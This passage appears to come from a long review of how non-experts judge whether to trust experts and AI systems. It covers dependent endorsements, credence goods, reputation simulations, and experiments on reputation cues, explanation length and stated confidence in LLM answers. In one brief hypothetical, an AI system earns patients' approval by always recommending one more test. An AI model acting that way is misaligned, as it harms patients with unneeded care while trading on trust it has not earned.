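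The experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could arise because companies pay for studies of their most promising drugs. Often both experts have something to gain, and a bias that a whole field shares is hard for an outsider to detect.

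Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of whether to trust an expert. He argues that non-experts can check some past answers without the expert's knowledge, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and easy to check later. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to tell. Likewise, a customer who could not have repaired an air conditioner can feel that it is working again. Someone who repeatedly gives the right answer to questions with thousands of possible answers is unlikely to be guessing.

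Once a novice has verified a few experts by their track records, she can extend some trust to the people they trained or vouch for. But she often has no access to those records. Goldman's example is a juror, who can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) point out in *Non experts* that Goldman doesn't explain how to combine the five sources of evidence. They also object that he and his successors assume novices are competent and unbiased. Bayes' rule offers a way to combine the evidence, but the novice would need a likelihood ratio for each source and would have to know how much the sources repeat one another.

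### When ten endorsements count as one

If a reviewer is 1.5 times as likely to endorse a good agent as a mediocre one, ten independent endorsements are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely for a good agent. If one reviewer tests the agent and nine others copy the verdict, the ten endorsements together are only 1.5 times as likely for a good agent.

Goldman proves this for two people. Let X and Y stand for their endorsements and G for the agent's being good. The likelihood ratio for both endorsements together is

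[P(X given G) ÷ P(X given not-G)] × [P(Y given X and G) ÷ P(Y given X and not-G)].

The first bracket is the weight of X's endorsement alone. If the second person always copies the first, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and does not change the result.

The second bracket still equals 1 when the copying is imperfect. The second person might agree with the first 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as the rate is the same whether the agent is good or mediocre. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a student who rolls a die for each question in a logic exam. He copies his neighbour's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. They disagree on a sixth of the questions, and if the neighbour is reliable, he is right more often than not. But anyone who already knows the neighbour's answer learns nothing from his. Occasional disagreement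 among reviewers therefore doesn't show that they are independent.

People who reach the same opinion without copying each other don't necessarily provide separate evidence for it. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by its strut and one person who judges it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say the chicken is male and the one person says it is female, an onlooker should consider the two equally likely. The millions were certain to agree, even if they had never met, because they used the same method. Similarly, when ten reviewers run the same benchmark on an AI system and get the same result, their agreement shows that they ran it properly, but it doesn't provide ten separate pieces of evidence that the benchmark measures skill.

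A few independent reviewers can outweigh a large group that repeats one endorsement. If each independent rejection favours "mediocre" over "good" by 1.5 to 1, three rejections together favour it by about 3.4 to 1. A thousand copies of one endorsement favour "good" by only 1.5 to 1, because the copies add no evidence to the original.

Other philosophers think Goldman is too quick to dismiss the number of experts who hold a view. Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number. Jennifer Lackey, whose objection Barnett discusses, points out that people who rely on someone else often do so critically. They may check the answer, or at least consider whether the source is reliable, before accepting it.

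Barnett replies that a second opinion adds nothing if someone could have predicted with certainty that it would agree with the first. But if the second person might have disagreed on finding a mistake, their agreement is evidence.

Such checking can provide stronger evidence than a separate opinion. Suppose a second reviewer reads the first one's endorsement, always confirms it if it is right, and withdraws it half the time if it is wrong. Her confirmation is then twice as likely when the endorsement is right as when it is wrong, a ratio of 2 to 1. That is stronger evidence than an independent endorsement with a ratio of 1.5 to 1, even though she depends entirely on someone else's work. So when a novice sees several endorsements, she should ask how likely each endorser would have been to object if the agent were mediocre.

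The same reasoning applies to a reputation made up of novices' own impressions. One novice learns almost nothing from reading a single decision, but if 1,000 novices each read one decision by a good agent and their mistakes were independent, their combined approvals and rejections would typically favour "good" by about 160 to 1. The mistakes are not independent if the same fluent style impresses all the novices. Their impressions then resemble the chicken judgments, and all 1,000 together may be little more informative than one.

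### Goods whose quality the buyer can't check

Customers can base a reputation only on what they notice. Economists distinguish goods by when a buyer can learn their quality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's examples in *The Economics of Credence Goods* are petrol, whose characteristics a buyer already knows; clothes, which a buyer can inspect before paying; and wine, which a buyer has to drink to judge. A buyer may never learn the quality of a credence good, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973.

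In some markets, the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Repairs and medical treatment are standard examples. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a customer who can see whether his car runs after a repair but, if it does, can't tell whether it needed a new engine or only an adjustment.

How a dishonest garage would cheat a customer depends on what he can observe. If he pays only when the car works but can't see what the mechanic did, the garage makes the cheap repair and charges for the expensive one, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call overcharging. If he asks to see the replaced parts, the garage can no longer charge for work it didn't do, but it may do expensive work the car didn't need, which they call overtreatment.

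They cite some evidence that this happens. In a Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to receive one of seven major operations. Doctors' families may also be healthier or more reluctant to have surgery, so overtreatment may not explain the whole difference. A US Department of Transportation survey estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

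An expert can earn a good reputation among customers while recommending work they don't need. A garage that replaced the engine of every car that broke down would have satisfied customers whose cars ran well. They could report truthfully and independently that it fixed their cars, and its reputation would be a good guide to whether it could fix the next one, but not to whether that car needed a new engine. An AI system that always recommended one more test could earn patients' approval in the same way.

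Poor information can also change what sellers offer. In the used-car model in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), owners know the quality of their own cars, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so any car with quality above zero is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Suppose the price is p. Owners sell only cars that are worth p or less to them, so the average quality on sale is p/2. A buyer values an average car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. If the price falls, the best remaining cars leave the market and the average quality falls too. No one buys a car at any price, although nearly every sale would have benefited both sides.

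Akerlof describes markets in which buyers judge each item by a statistic for the whole group. A seller who improves quality raises the group's average and shares most of the benefit with competitors, so sellers have an incentive to sell poor goods. If novices judged every AI system by what they had heard about AI in general, a developer that made its system more reliable would gain little. A reputation attached to one developer or one system gives more of the benefit to whoever earned it. Certification and disclosure are other possible remedies.

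Reputation can do more to protect people from bad cars than from bad diagnoses. The buyer of a bad car finds out after driving it for a while and can warn others, but someone who buys an unnecessary repair because of a bad diagnosis may never learn that it was unnecessary.

### How a group can learn whom to trust

A reputation can come to reflect skill even if nobody reasons about track records. *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* (Douven and Kriegeskorte, 2026) shows this with a simulation in which each agent gives the answers of one real person. The answers come from an earlier study in which 376 people judged the probability of 1,200 general-knowledge claims, such as that the first handheld calculator was built before 1975. Half of the claims were true.

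Every agent has an urn that at first contains one ball for each member of the group, including itself. In each round it picks a claim at random and draws a ball to decide whom to consult. The simulation reveals whether the claim is true and scores the agent's own answer and the consulted member's answer by the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth (the Brier score). If the other member did better, the agent adds a ball with that member's name, and otherwise it adds one with its own. Members who often do better than those who consult them therefore become more likely to be drawn again.

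In a typical run of 1,000 rounds, how often the others consulted an agent came to correlate at about 0.81 with the number of claims it classified correctly and at about −0.53 with its average Brier score, where lower is better. Douven and Kriegeskorte also tested a version with shared reputation, in which all the agents draw from one pool containing everyone's balls. Over 1,000 simulations of each version, the group with the shared pool identified its best members faster and more accurately, though the gains in correlation were fairly small.

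They also report that agents do better by consulting others than by relying on themselves. This is weaker evidence, because the simulation credits an agent with whichever answer turned out closer to the truth, its own or the one it was given. With that scoring, consulting someone can never make an agent worse off, but a person who has to act before the truth comes out can't choose this way.

The simulation assumes that each agent learns the truth immediately and without effort after every consultation. In Goldman's terms, every esoteric claim becomes easy to check, so the simulated agents never face the patient's problem of judging an expert whose answers may stay unconfirmed for months or forever. The pool also contains no copied opinions, because an agent adds another member's ball only after seeing that member do better on an actual claim.

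Suppose instead that the agents were novices who added a ball whenever an answer looked right to them. With the approval rates from the first example, a good member would earn 60 balls for every 55 earned by a mediocre one over the same number of consultations. Early luck could easily outweigh so small a difference, because members who happened to gain balls first would then be drawn more often. Douven and Kriegeskorte say their aim is purely descriptive: they show how trust could come to follow performance, and leave open when such trust is justified.

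Feedback matters to experts as well as to the people who judge them. In *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, Waters and Gobet argue that real expertise develops only where events follow regular patterns, people get fast and accurate feedback, and they practise for a long time. Chess meets all three conditions, but long-range political forecasting does not. Waters and Gobet cite research by Philip Tetlock in which experts' medium- and long-term predictions were no better than chance.

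In chess, a rating based on results shows who is good. Where no such measure exists, people have to rely on what an expert's peers think. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues call experts identified this way "respect experts". Their reputation may be deserved, but their peers may lack good feedback too. If nobody who contributes to a reputation can tell good work from bad, a bad expert is as likely to have it as a good one, and a novice should give it no weight, however little else she has to go on.

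The quality of feedback can also vary within one profession. Waters and Gobet cite Kahneman's observation that therapists get quick, continuous feedback during treatment but seldom find out whether their long-term predictions were right. A therapist could deserve a good reputation for treatment and have no skill at long-term prediction. Similarly, an AI system may earn its reputation on programming tasks, where a user can run the code to see whether it works. That reputation is weaker evidence of its skill at diagnosing a disease that takes months to become apparent.

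### Believing an expert and following a recommendation

The discussion so far has treated reputation as evidence that an agent is good at its task. But a patient who accepts a diagnosis still has to decide what to do about it. Bennett (2022), in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, argues that this decision takes a different kind of trust. He calls believing what an expert says "epistemic trust", and believing that one should do what the expert advises "recommendation trust".

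His main example is a 43-year-old woman who has breast cancer with no sign of spread. Her doctor recommends surgery, radiation and chemotherapy, and explains that the chemotherapy will cause months of great discomfort. She has recently divorced and returned to work. She may accept everything the doctor says about the disease and still doubt that the doctor has understood how much her job matters to her. In that case she has a good reason not to follow the advice, even though she believes the doctor.

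The patient needs reason to think that the doctor understands her values and has good grounds for believing that the treatment serves them. The doctor doesn't need to share those values, and one who would choose differently in her place could still give her excellent advice.

A doctor's reputation for medical skill is weaker evidence when the right treatment also depends on the patient's aims. Suppose a patient is 90% sure that her doctor has the facts right and 60% sure that, if so, the recommended treatment suits her aims. She should be 54% sure of both. Even a perfect reputation for getting the facts right could raise this only to 60%.

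Bennett considers four signs of trustworthiness that the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed for judging scientists: credentials, honesty, willingness to answer objections, and agreement among experts. He thinks honesty and willingness to answer objections remain useful when an expert gives advice. Credentials and agreement are less useful, because an expert can know all about a disease without knowing what matters to a patient. Both can even count against the advice if someone has reason to think that experts come from a privileged group with different priorities, since agreement among them may only show that they share those priorities.

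One objection is that values affect factual claims too. Epidemiologists, for instance, have to decide whether it is worse to forecast too many infections or too few. Bennett accepts this but thinks the distinction still holds. A person may agree that the forecasts should err on the side of caution and still suspect that the policy based on them will suit people who can work from home better than those who can't.

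A patient who can't judge an AI system's diagnosis still knows her own aims. She can tell whether the system asked about her job before recommending a treatment that would keep her off work for months. If it did, she can check whether the reasons it gives for the treatment take her answer into account. She has direct evidence about this part of the decision, so the system's reputation should count for less here.

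## Do novices in fact give reputation more weight than experts do?

Novices often have good reason to rely on reputation more than experts do, but few researchers have studied whether they do. Experiments show that reputation can change how much people trust an agent, and some users with little knowledge mention reputation in interviews. Neither result shows that reputation affects novices more than it affects experts.

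No published study appears to have tested the whole claim. In the closest one, an experiment with chess players, an adviser's rating changed the behaviour of weaker and stronger players by about the same amount.

### What a test would have to measure

Suppose some users hear that an agent has a good reputation and others hear that the same agent has a poor one. The difference in their trust is the effect of reputation, E. The claim is that

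E(novice) − E(expert) > 0,

and that this gap is wider when the agent's decisions are opaque. "More weight" here means that trust moves further when the reputation changes.

A full test would vary the agent's reputation and the opacity of its decisions, and compare novices with experts. Many studies do one of these things. For example, Chavaillaz and colleagues compared airport screeners with students but did not vary the reputation of the automated aid. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (Khati, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines 88 papers on trust, 18 of them about language models in software engineering. It lists as an open question whether the factors that shape trust differ between expert and novice developers, a broader question than the one about reputation.

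Opacity is the hardest of the three to vary well, because the same answer can be opaque to a novice and clear to an expert. The averaging model from the previous section shows why this matters. The table gives the rise in each user's estimate of an agent's skill when the figure suggested by its reputation rises by 10 points:

| What the user has to go on besides reputation | Knowledgeable user | Novice | Gap |
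|---|---|---|---|
| An answer that both can judge | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| An answer that only the knowledgeable user can judge well | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| No answer, or one that neither can judge | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Novices and experts both give reputation more weight as answers become harder to judge, but they differ most when experts can judge an answer and novices can't. A researcher who compared answers that both groups could easily judge with answers that neither could judge would find no difference between the groups, even if novices do give reputation more weight than experts. To avoid this, she would first have to check that the experts could tell the agent's right answers from its wrong ones and that the novices could not.

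She could also measure users' trust twice, before and after they read the answer. A good reputation should raise trust about equally among novices and experts at first, then matter less to the experts once they have read the answer and can judge it.

Researchers can randomly assign an agent's reputation but not a person's years of experience, so experts and novices may also differ in other ways, such as age or suspicion of machines. Researchers could address this by recruiting chess players and bridge players and having an agent advise all of them on both games. Each person would then be an expert in one game and a novice in the other, so differences in people's general tendency to trust would largely cancel out.

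### Why psychologists would expect the effect

The main theoretical support comes from the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed to explain how people form attitudes. In this model, people judge a message by its content if they are both able and motivated to think about it carefully, a process called "elaboration." If they lack either the ability or the motivation, they tend to rely on cues outside the content, such as who the source is.

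*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) applies this model and similar ones to AI. It counts people as lacking ability if they lack domain knowledge, knowledge about AI, or spare mental capacity. The patient with joint pain has every reason to think hard about her diagnosis but cannot judge it, so the theory predicts that she will rely on other cues. It predicts the same for a rheumatologist who could judge the diagnosis but has thirty more to read before going home. Under this theory, experts would also rely on reputation when they are short of time.

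Liao and Sundar named their MATCH model after its parts: the AI model, the system's "affordances", trustworthiness cues and heuristics. Users cannot directly observe an AI model's ability, the intentions behind it or the soundness of its process. Instead, they get cues from the system's answers, from information about the system such as accuracy figures, and from the design of the interface. A user can examine a cue carefully or apply a heuristic, a rule of thumb that links the cue to trustworthiness. For example, a certificate from a regulator may trigger the rule that one should follow an authority.

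The example used to illustrate the MATCH model is HealthChecker, an imaginary app that suggests diagnoses, with two imaginary users. Eric has no medical or AI expertise, and Jessie is a primary care doctor. MATCH implies that a regulator's certificate on the app should raise Eric's trust more than Jessie's, because she can examine the diagnoses.

MATCH is a conceptual model, and Liao and Sundar did not test this prediction. They also leave out trust in the company or brand behind a system, which is a large part of what people usually mean by reputation, though their model does cover other users' reviews and outside certification.

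The theory also leaves open which cue a novice will use. Liao and Sundar cite focus groups with 109 people in which reputation and other users' endorsements were among the common reasons for trusting a website. They also cite a survey of 2,500 people in which the most common reason was how the site looked. A novice who ignored an agent's reputation and trusted it for its polished design would fit the elaboration likelihood model but would be a counterexample to the claim about reputation.

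A novice might also rely on her own opinion. In another study that Liao and Sundar cite, people took an AI system's agreement with their judgment as a sign of its ability. Liao and Sundar consider this a reasonable rule for an expert but often a bad one for a novice, whose judgment is a poor standard for assessing the system.

The psychological theory and Bayes' rule both suggest that novices should respond more to reputation than experts do, so finding that they do would not show which explanation is right. The two make different predictions when a reputation is uninformative. If a user learns that an agent's good reviews all come from people who could not judge its answers, someone following Bayes' rule would ignore the reviews, while someone using a rule of thumb might still trust the agent more. An experiment that varied the source of the reputation could distinguish the two explanations.

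### Chess players who knew their adviser's rating

*When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) reports an experiment with 102 players at chess tournaments in Lebanon. Each player judged which side was ahead, and by how much, in 20 positions from past games, choosing from four numbers each time. The players then saw an adviser's answers and could change their own. Each player earned $10 if one of their answers, picked at random, was right.

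For ten of the positions, the adviser was an International Master with a chess rating of 2,335, higher than that of anyone in the study. The rating works here like a reputation based on results. His answers were right 75% of the time. For the other ten, the adviser was an unrated casual player who was right 15% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers told 54 of the players which adviser they had, and told the other 48 only that the two were equally likely.

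Bouacida and colleagues divided the players into a weaker and a stronger half by rating. Before any advice, the weaker half judged 31% of positions correctly and the stronger half 42%. The table shows how often players kept their own answer when the adviser had given a different one:

| What players knew about the adviser | Weaker players | Stronger players |
|---|---|---|
| Unrated player | 78.8% | 83.9% |
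| Rated 2,335 | 46.8% | 52.5% |
| Could be either | 64.3% | 79.7% |

When players knew who the adviser was, the adviser's standing had almost the same effect on weaker and stronger players. The weaker half kept their own answers 32.0 percentage points less often with the master than with the unrated player, and the stronger half 31.4 points less often. Standing had more effect on the stronger half when only switches to the adviser's exact answer are counted. They made such switches 33 points more often with the master than with the unrated player, compared with 25 points for the weaker half.

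The master's answers were also better than the unrated player's, so these differences could partly reflect the content of the advice. That effect is probably small, because Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that players could tell good advice from bad when they did not know who had given it. The sample size is a bigger problem, since chance alone could hide a gap of about ten points in either direction. The uncertainty is even larger than that because each player gave several answers.

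The experiment is also a weak test of the claim because neither half of the players could judge the positions well. The weaker half did little better than the 25% they would have got right by guessing, and the stronger half were wrong more often than right. The averaging model predicts no gap between two groups when neither can judge the answer, and these players were close to that case. The master was also so much better than everyone else that any player who was right less than 75% of the time would have done best to always follow him, so perfectly rational players from both halves would have behaved identically.

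Weaker players lost more accuracy by ignoring the master, which looks like evidence against the claim that novices give reputation more weight. Bouacida and colleagues estimated how much each player's accuracy would have risen if they had followed advice whenever the adviser was generally more accurate than they were. After advice from the master, the estimated gain was 30.0 percentage points for the weaker half of players and 22.0 for the stronger half. Among players who knew the adviser's rating, the gains were 27.7 and 21.1 points, a difference that was not significant. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

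The weaker players had more to gain from the master, so ignoring him equally often led to a larger loss. That loss therefore does not mean that they gave his rating less weight. The master's advice raised the share of correct answers by 9.6 points in both halves, from 32.9% to 42.5% among the weaker players and from 41.2% to 50.8% among the stronger ones. The experiment does count against the idea that people with little skill readily defer to a reputation. About half the time, the weaker players stuck to an answer that a far better player had contradicted, although they knew his rating and, as regular tournament players, roughly knew their own strength.

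Both advisers were human, so the result may not carry over to AI systems. The researchers avoided computer advice because chess players treat a chess engine's analysis as the gold standard.

### Experiments that changed the reputation or the label

In *The Development of Overtrust* (2021), Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach had 110 people imagine leaving their cat at home with a feeding robot during a 28-day safari. Half read enthusiastic customer reviews of the robot and half read disappointed ones. Separately, half saw a video of the robot preparing food successfully and half saw it fail. On each day of the imaginary trip, participants chose between an entertaining jungle tour and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the feeding. The robot worked until the fourth week, then failed on three days in a row, and the cat died if the participant did not check.

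At the start, people who had read good reviews rated their trust at 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and people who had read bad ones at 4.7. After a week of experience with the robot, the reviews no longer made a significant difference. After the failures, people who had read good reviews reported less trust (2.98) than those who had read bad ones (3.87), perhaps because praise had made the failures more disappointing. The reviews had no significant effect on how often people checked or on how many cats died.

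The video had a much larger effect at the start, with ratings of 6.5 after a success and 3.5 after a failure. But when participants gave a quick trust rating on a seven-point scale after each item, their ratings after good and bad reviews differed by almost two points, slightly more than their ratings after the two videos. The video far outweighed the reviews only in the fuller questionnaire, which participants completed when they had both kinds of information.

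This is consistent with people setting reputation aside once they have direct evidence they can understand, and anyone can see whether a robot has filled a bowl. But the two measures used different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. Ullrich and colleagues also had no condition in which the robot's performance was hard to judge, and they did not compare experts with novices.

We can estimate from the study how many people a proper test would need. The initial difference of 0.6 points only just reached statistical significance with 110 people. With one rating per person and the same spread of ratings, it would take about four times as many people, or 440, to detect a 0.6-point gap between reputation's effect on novices and its effect on experts with the same precision. Detecting a 0.6-point change in that gap between clear and opaque decisions would take about sixteen times as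 many people as the original study, or 1,760. Fewer people would be enough if each rated several agents.

*The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, used a task closer to the patient's problem. In an online experiment with simulated medical X-rays, participants received support described as coming from an AI system, a human expert or a human novice. They trusted the "expert" most, then the "AI", then the "novice", and judged reliability in the same order. Trust fell when the support made mistakes and recovered when it became perfect again, and participants forgave all three to a similar degree.

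The difference between the two human labels is more useful here than the comparison with the AI, which also changes whether the adviser is a person. This difference suggests that a single word about competence can change trust. But Rieger and colleagues varied the label and the adviser's mistakes, not the user's knowledge. To test whether the label matters more to people who can't read X-rays, someone would have to run the same task with radiologists.

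### Comparisons between users who know more and less

In *Research on factors affecting trust formation of generative AI agents*, Gong and Gong (2026) surveyed 312 people in China who used AI to develop software but were not professional programmers. Respondents rated their own expertise in the area where they used the agent, how closely the agent followed their instructions and goals, and how reliable it was.

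Contrary to their expectation, Gong and Gong found that people with more confidence in their expertise based their view of the agent's reliability more on whether it seemed to follow their intentions. On seven-point scales, each additional point for following intentions went with 0.52 more points for reliability among respondents with high confidence, and 0.28 more among those with low confidence.

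This result fits the idea that knowledgeable users draw more on direct evidence, because a user finds out whether an agent followed her instructions largely by examining its work, and someone who understands the work can do that better. If following intentions were instead a secondary cue, the result would count against the theory that people with less ability rely more on such cues. The support for the direct-evidence idea is weak, because the difference between the groups explained only 1.6% of the variation in perceived reliability and all the ratings came from one questionnaire. People's ratings of their own expertise can also mislead, as they did in the restaurant game, and the survey did not measure reputation.

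*Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) reports results very close to the predicted pattern in one scenario, but Google's Gemini language model played all the users, following descriptions of each character's skill and habits of thought. Less skilled users trusted an AI assistant more when told it had advanced abilities, with ratings of 4.45 on a five-point scale compared with 3.5 otherwise. Experts trusted it less when told this, at 1.35 compared with 2.05. These ratings show how a language model portrays novices and experts, and the model may have learned from human writing that novices are easily impressed.

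Chua and colleagues also report a study of 32 participants who played the strategy game StarCraft II. The abstract describes these participants as the simulated characters, but the main text describes them as real players. According to the main text, novices rated their trust in a superhuman AI opponent at 4.80 when they knew it was superhuman and 3.50 when they did not, while experts rated it at 4.60 and 3.25. Trust was therefore 1.30 points higher for novices who knew and 1.35 points higher for experts who knew, but players of intermediate skill trusted the AI less when they knew. If these were real players, the result gives no sign of a difference between novices and experts. However, dividing 32 people among three skill levels and three kinds of opponent leaves only three or four in each group, and trusting an opponent differs from trusting an adviser.

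### What users report relying on

Interviews are better for learning which cues people notice than for measuring how much weight they give each one. For *EUCA* (2021), Jin, Fan and colleagues interviewed 32 laypeople about AI systems for decisions in health, safety, finance and education. Participants selected and sorted cards showing twelve kinds of information, such as the features behind a prediction, similar past cases and the system's performance. No card described what other people thought of the system. Even if every participant had brought up reputation anyway, the study could not have shown whether novices give it more weight than experts do, because it included no experts.

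Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Humans, AI, and Context*, interviewed 20 regular users of Merlin, a free app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Seven users knew little about birds, six had medium knowledge and seven knew a lot. Most judged the app's ability from their own experience of using it. Three of those with little knowledge said they could not really tell how accurate it was, and one of them inferred from its popularity that "it would be pretty accurate".

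That remark fits the theory well, but it is the only one of its kind that Kim and colleagues report. The developers' reputation came up more widely. Users believed the app worked on sound principles because the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, a respected centre of bird research, had made it. One user who knew little about birds said they trusted the app for that reason.

Fourteen of the 20 users knew that the Cornell lab had made Merlin: all seven with high knowledge of birds, two of the six with medium knowledge and five of the seven with little. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates that a reputation can only influence people who have heard of it. Laboratory experiments remove this difference by telling everyone the same thing. Outside the laboratory, experts usually know more about who is respected in their field, so they could end up relying on reputation more than novices do.

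Kim and colleagues also found that some knowledgeable users sought other people's opinions on individual answers. One user who knew a lot about birds almost always sent an unfamiliar identification to more experienced birders before accepting it. The user's knowledge probably made it easier to find the right people to ask.

Skilled programmers also rely on reputation. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners about how they review proposed code changes. When a person wrote the change, 77.9% said the author's track record influenced their initial trust, and 59.6% named the author's experience. When an AI tool wrote it, 32.3% named the tool's reputation, and 57.5% named the expertise of the person who instructed it.

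These reviewers can read code, so the survey shows that some people who can judge the work still care about reputation. It can't show whether they care less than novices do, because it had no comparison group of people who couldn't read code. The share of people who select a cue also doesn't measure how much weight they give it. A reviewer may tick "track record" because it decides whether she trusts the work or because it changes how carefully she reads it.

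Rahman and colleagues also asked what most often convinces reviewers that they have checked a change enough to approve it. For changes written by AI, 55.2% chose their own reasoning through the critical cases and 23.8% chose tests that covered the risky behaviour. For changes written by people, the most common answer was tests (41.0%), followed by the reviewer's own reasoning (28.5%). Reputation may therefore shape an expert's trust before she reads the work and matter less once she has examined it.

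## What in an AI system's own answers do novices take as signs of expertise?

A novice who can't judge the content of an AI system's answer can still notice features such as its length, how confident it sounds, and whether it gives reasons and references. Like reputation, these are secondary cues, but they can change from one answer to the next, so they could in principle help her tell which answers to trust.

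People do respond to these cues. In most experiments, however, the cues help them only a little in telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Why detail means more from a person than from a language model

In people, specific detail is a fairly good sign of knowledge. For *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) asked 100 people to describe pictures on subjects such as famous authors and basketball, then tested their knowledge of those subjects. People who knew more gave more specific details (a correlation of 0.45), but there was no evidence that they used more words. Those who scored above 90% gave about three times as many details as those who scored below 50%.

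Another 160 people read the descriptions and judged which of two writers knew more. They were right 65% of the time after reading one description from each writer and 74% after twelve. Even the writers' scores on half the test could have predicted the better scorer on the other half only 79% of the time.

Some details were false, such as the claim that Stephen King wrote *Jurassic Park*. Bower and colleagues' estimates imply that each additional true detail multiplied the odds of a reader choosing its writer by about 1.4. A false detail multiplied the odds by about 1.15 if the reader had scored 50% on the subject, and made almost no difference if the reader had scored 90%. Readers who knew little therefore gave writers some credit for false details. This seldom misled them, because only 14% of the details were false.

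Detail is a useful sign of expertise in people because producing it usually takes knowledge. Someone who doesn't recognise the man in a photograph can't easily name him. But a language model can supply a name, a drug dose or a court case whether or not the detail is correct.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a medical student is right 65% of the time and gives a detailed, fluent explanation with 70% of her right diagnoses and 20% of her wrong ones. Hearing such an explanation raises the chance that she is right from 65% to 87%. Now suppose a language model is also right 65% of the time but gives such an explanation with 98% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. Its explanation raises the chance only to 66%.

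Fluency can still help a novice compare systems, since a system that writes nonsense is probably a poor adviser.

A model can produce references as easily as fluent prose. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people tended to trust answers with references, even invented or irrelevant ones. Trust usually fell once people checked the references and found them inaccurate. Novices can do part of this check, because they need no medical training to find out whether a source exists, though they may need a great deal to judge whether it is a good one.

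Ryser and colleagues also surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible output from language models. About two thirds of those who used the models said they had come across such output, and 58% of these said they recognized it by its poor content. Respondents couldn't report false answers that seemed good enough to go unnoticed.

### What models know and what readers think they know

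A language model can contain information about its reliability that readers never see. When it answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and the chosen option's probability tends to be higher when that option is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with the judgments of 301 people in the United States, most of whom lacked expertise in the subjects of the questions.

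In the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 122 participants read answers with default explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants' estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and between 0.3 and 0.4 for the participants.

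Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues included roughly equal numbers of questions on which a model had low and high confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. A reader who knew roughly how often these models are right on ordinary questions could have guessed too high. This would not explain the readers' low AUC, which depends on how they ranked the answers, not on how high their ratings were.

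The other 179 people read explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated certainty with three lengths. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest had about nine words and gave only the answer and the stated level of certainty.

Longer explanations made readers more confident than short ones did (Bayes factor of about 25 in favor of a difference). Yet readers were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (AUC of 0.54) than with nine-word explanations (0.57). They seem to have treated length itself as a sign of accuracy.

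The stated level of certainty had a strong effect too. Readers were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those worded as "sure". But Steyvers and colleagues had chosen the wording without regard to the model's actual probability, so it was uninformative.

To estimate the effect of accurate wording, the researchers kept only the ratings for which the stated confidence happened to match the model's probability. Among these, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People can therefore use stated confidence when it is informative. However, this result comes from selecting existing ratings, and nobody in the experiment used a system whose wording was accurate throughout.

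Readers who recognised a doubtful answer still did not improve on it overall. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Selecting the cases with accurate wording did not raise the share of questions participants got right.

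Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models might write explanations that are too convincing. First, developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. Second, a model that has produced an answer may then write the text that best fits it, even if the answer had a low probability. The experiments tested neither idea. The models used in them date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones may express their uncertainty better in words.

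### Do reasons make people accept wrong answers?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) directly tested how reasons affect trust. They recruited 125 high school graduates who had studied some science but probably couldn't solve problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from the DeepSeek R1 model, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

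The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth read an explanation of why the answer was right, which another model had written afterwards. The last group read arguments both for and against the answer. The table adds d′, calculated from the published rates:

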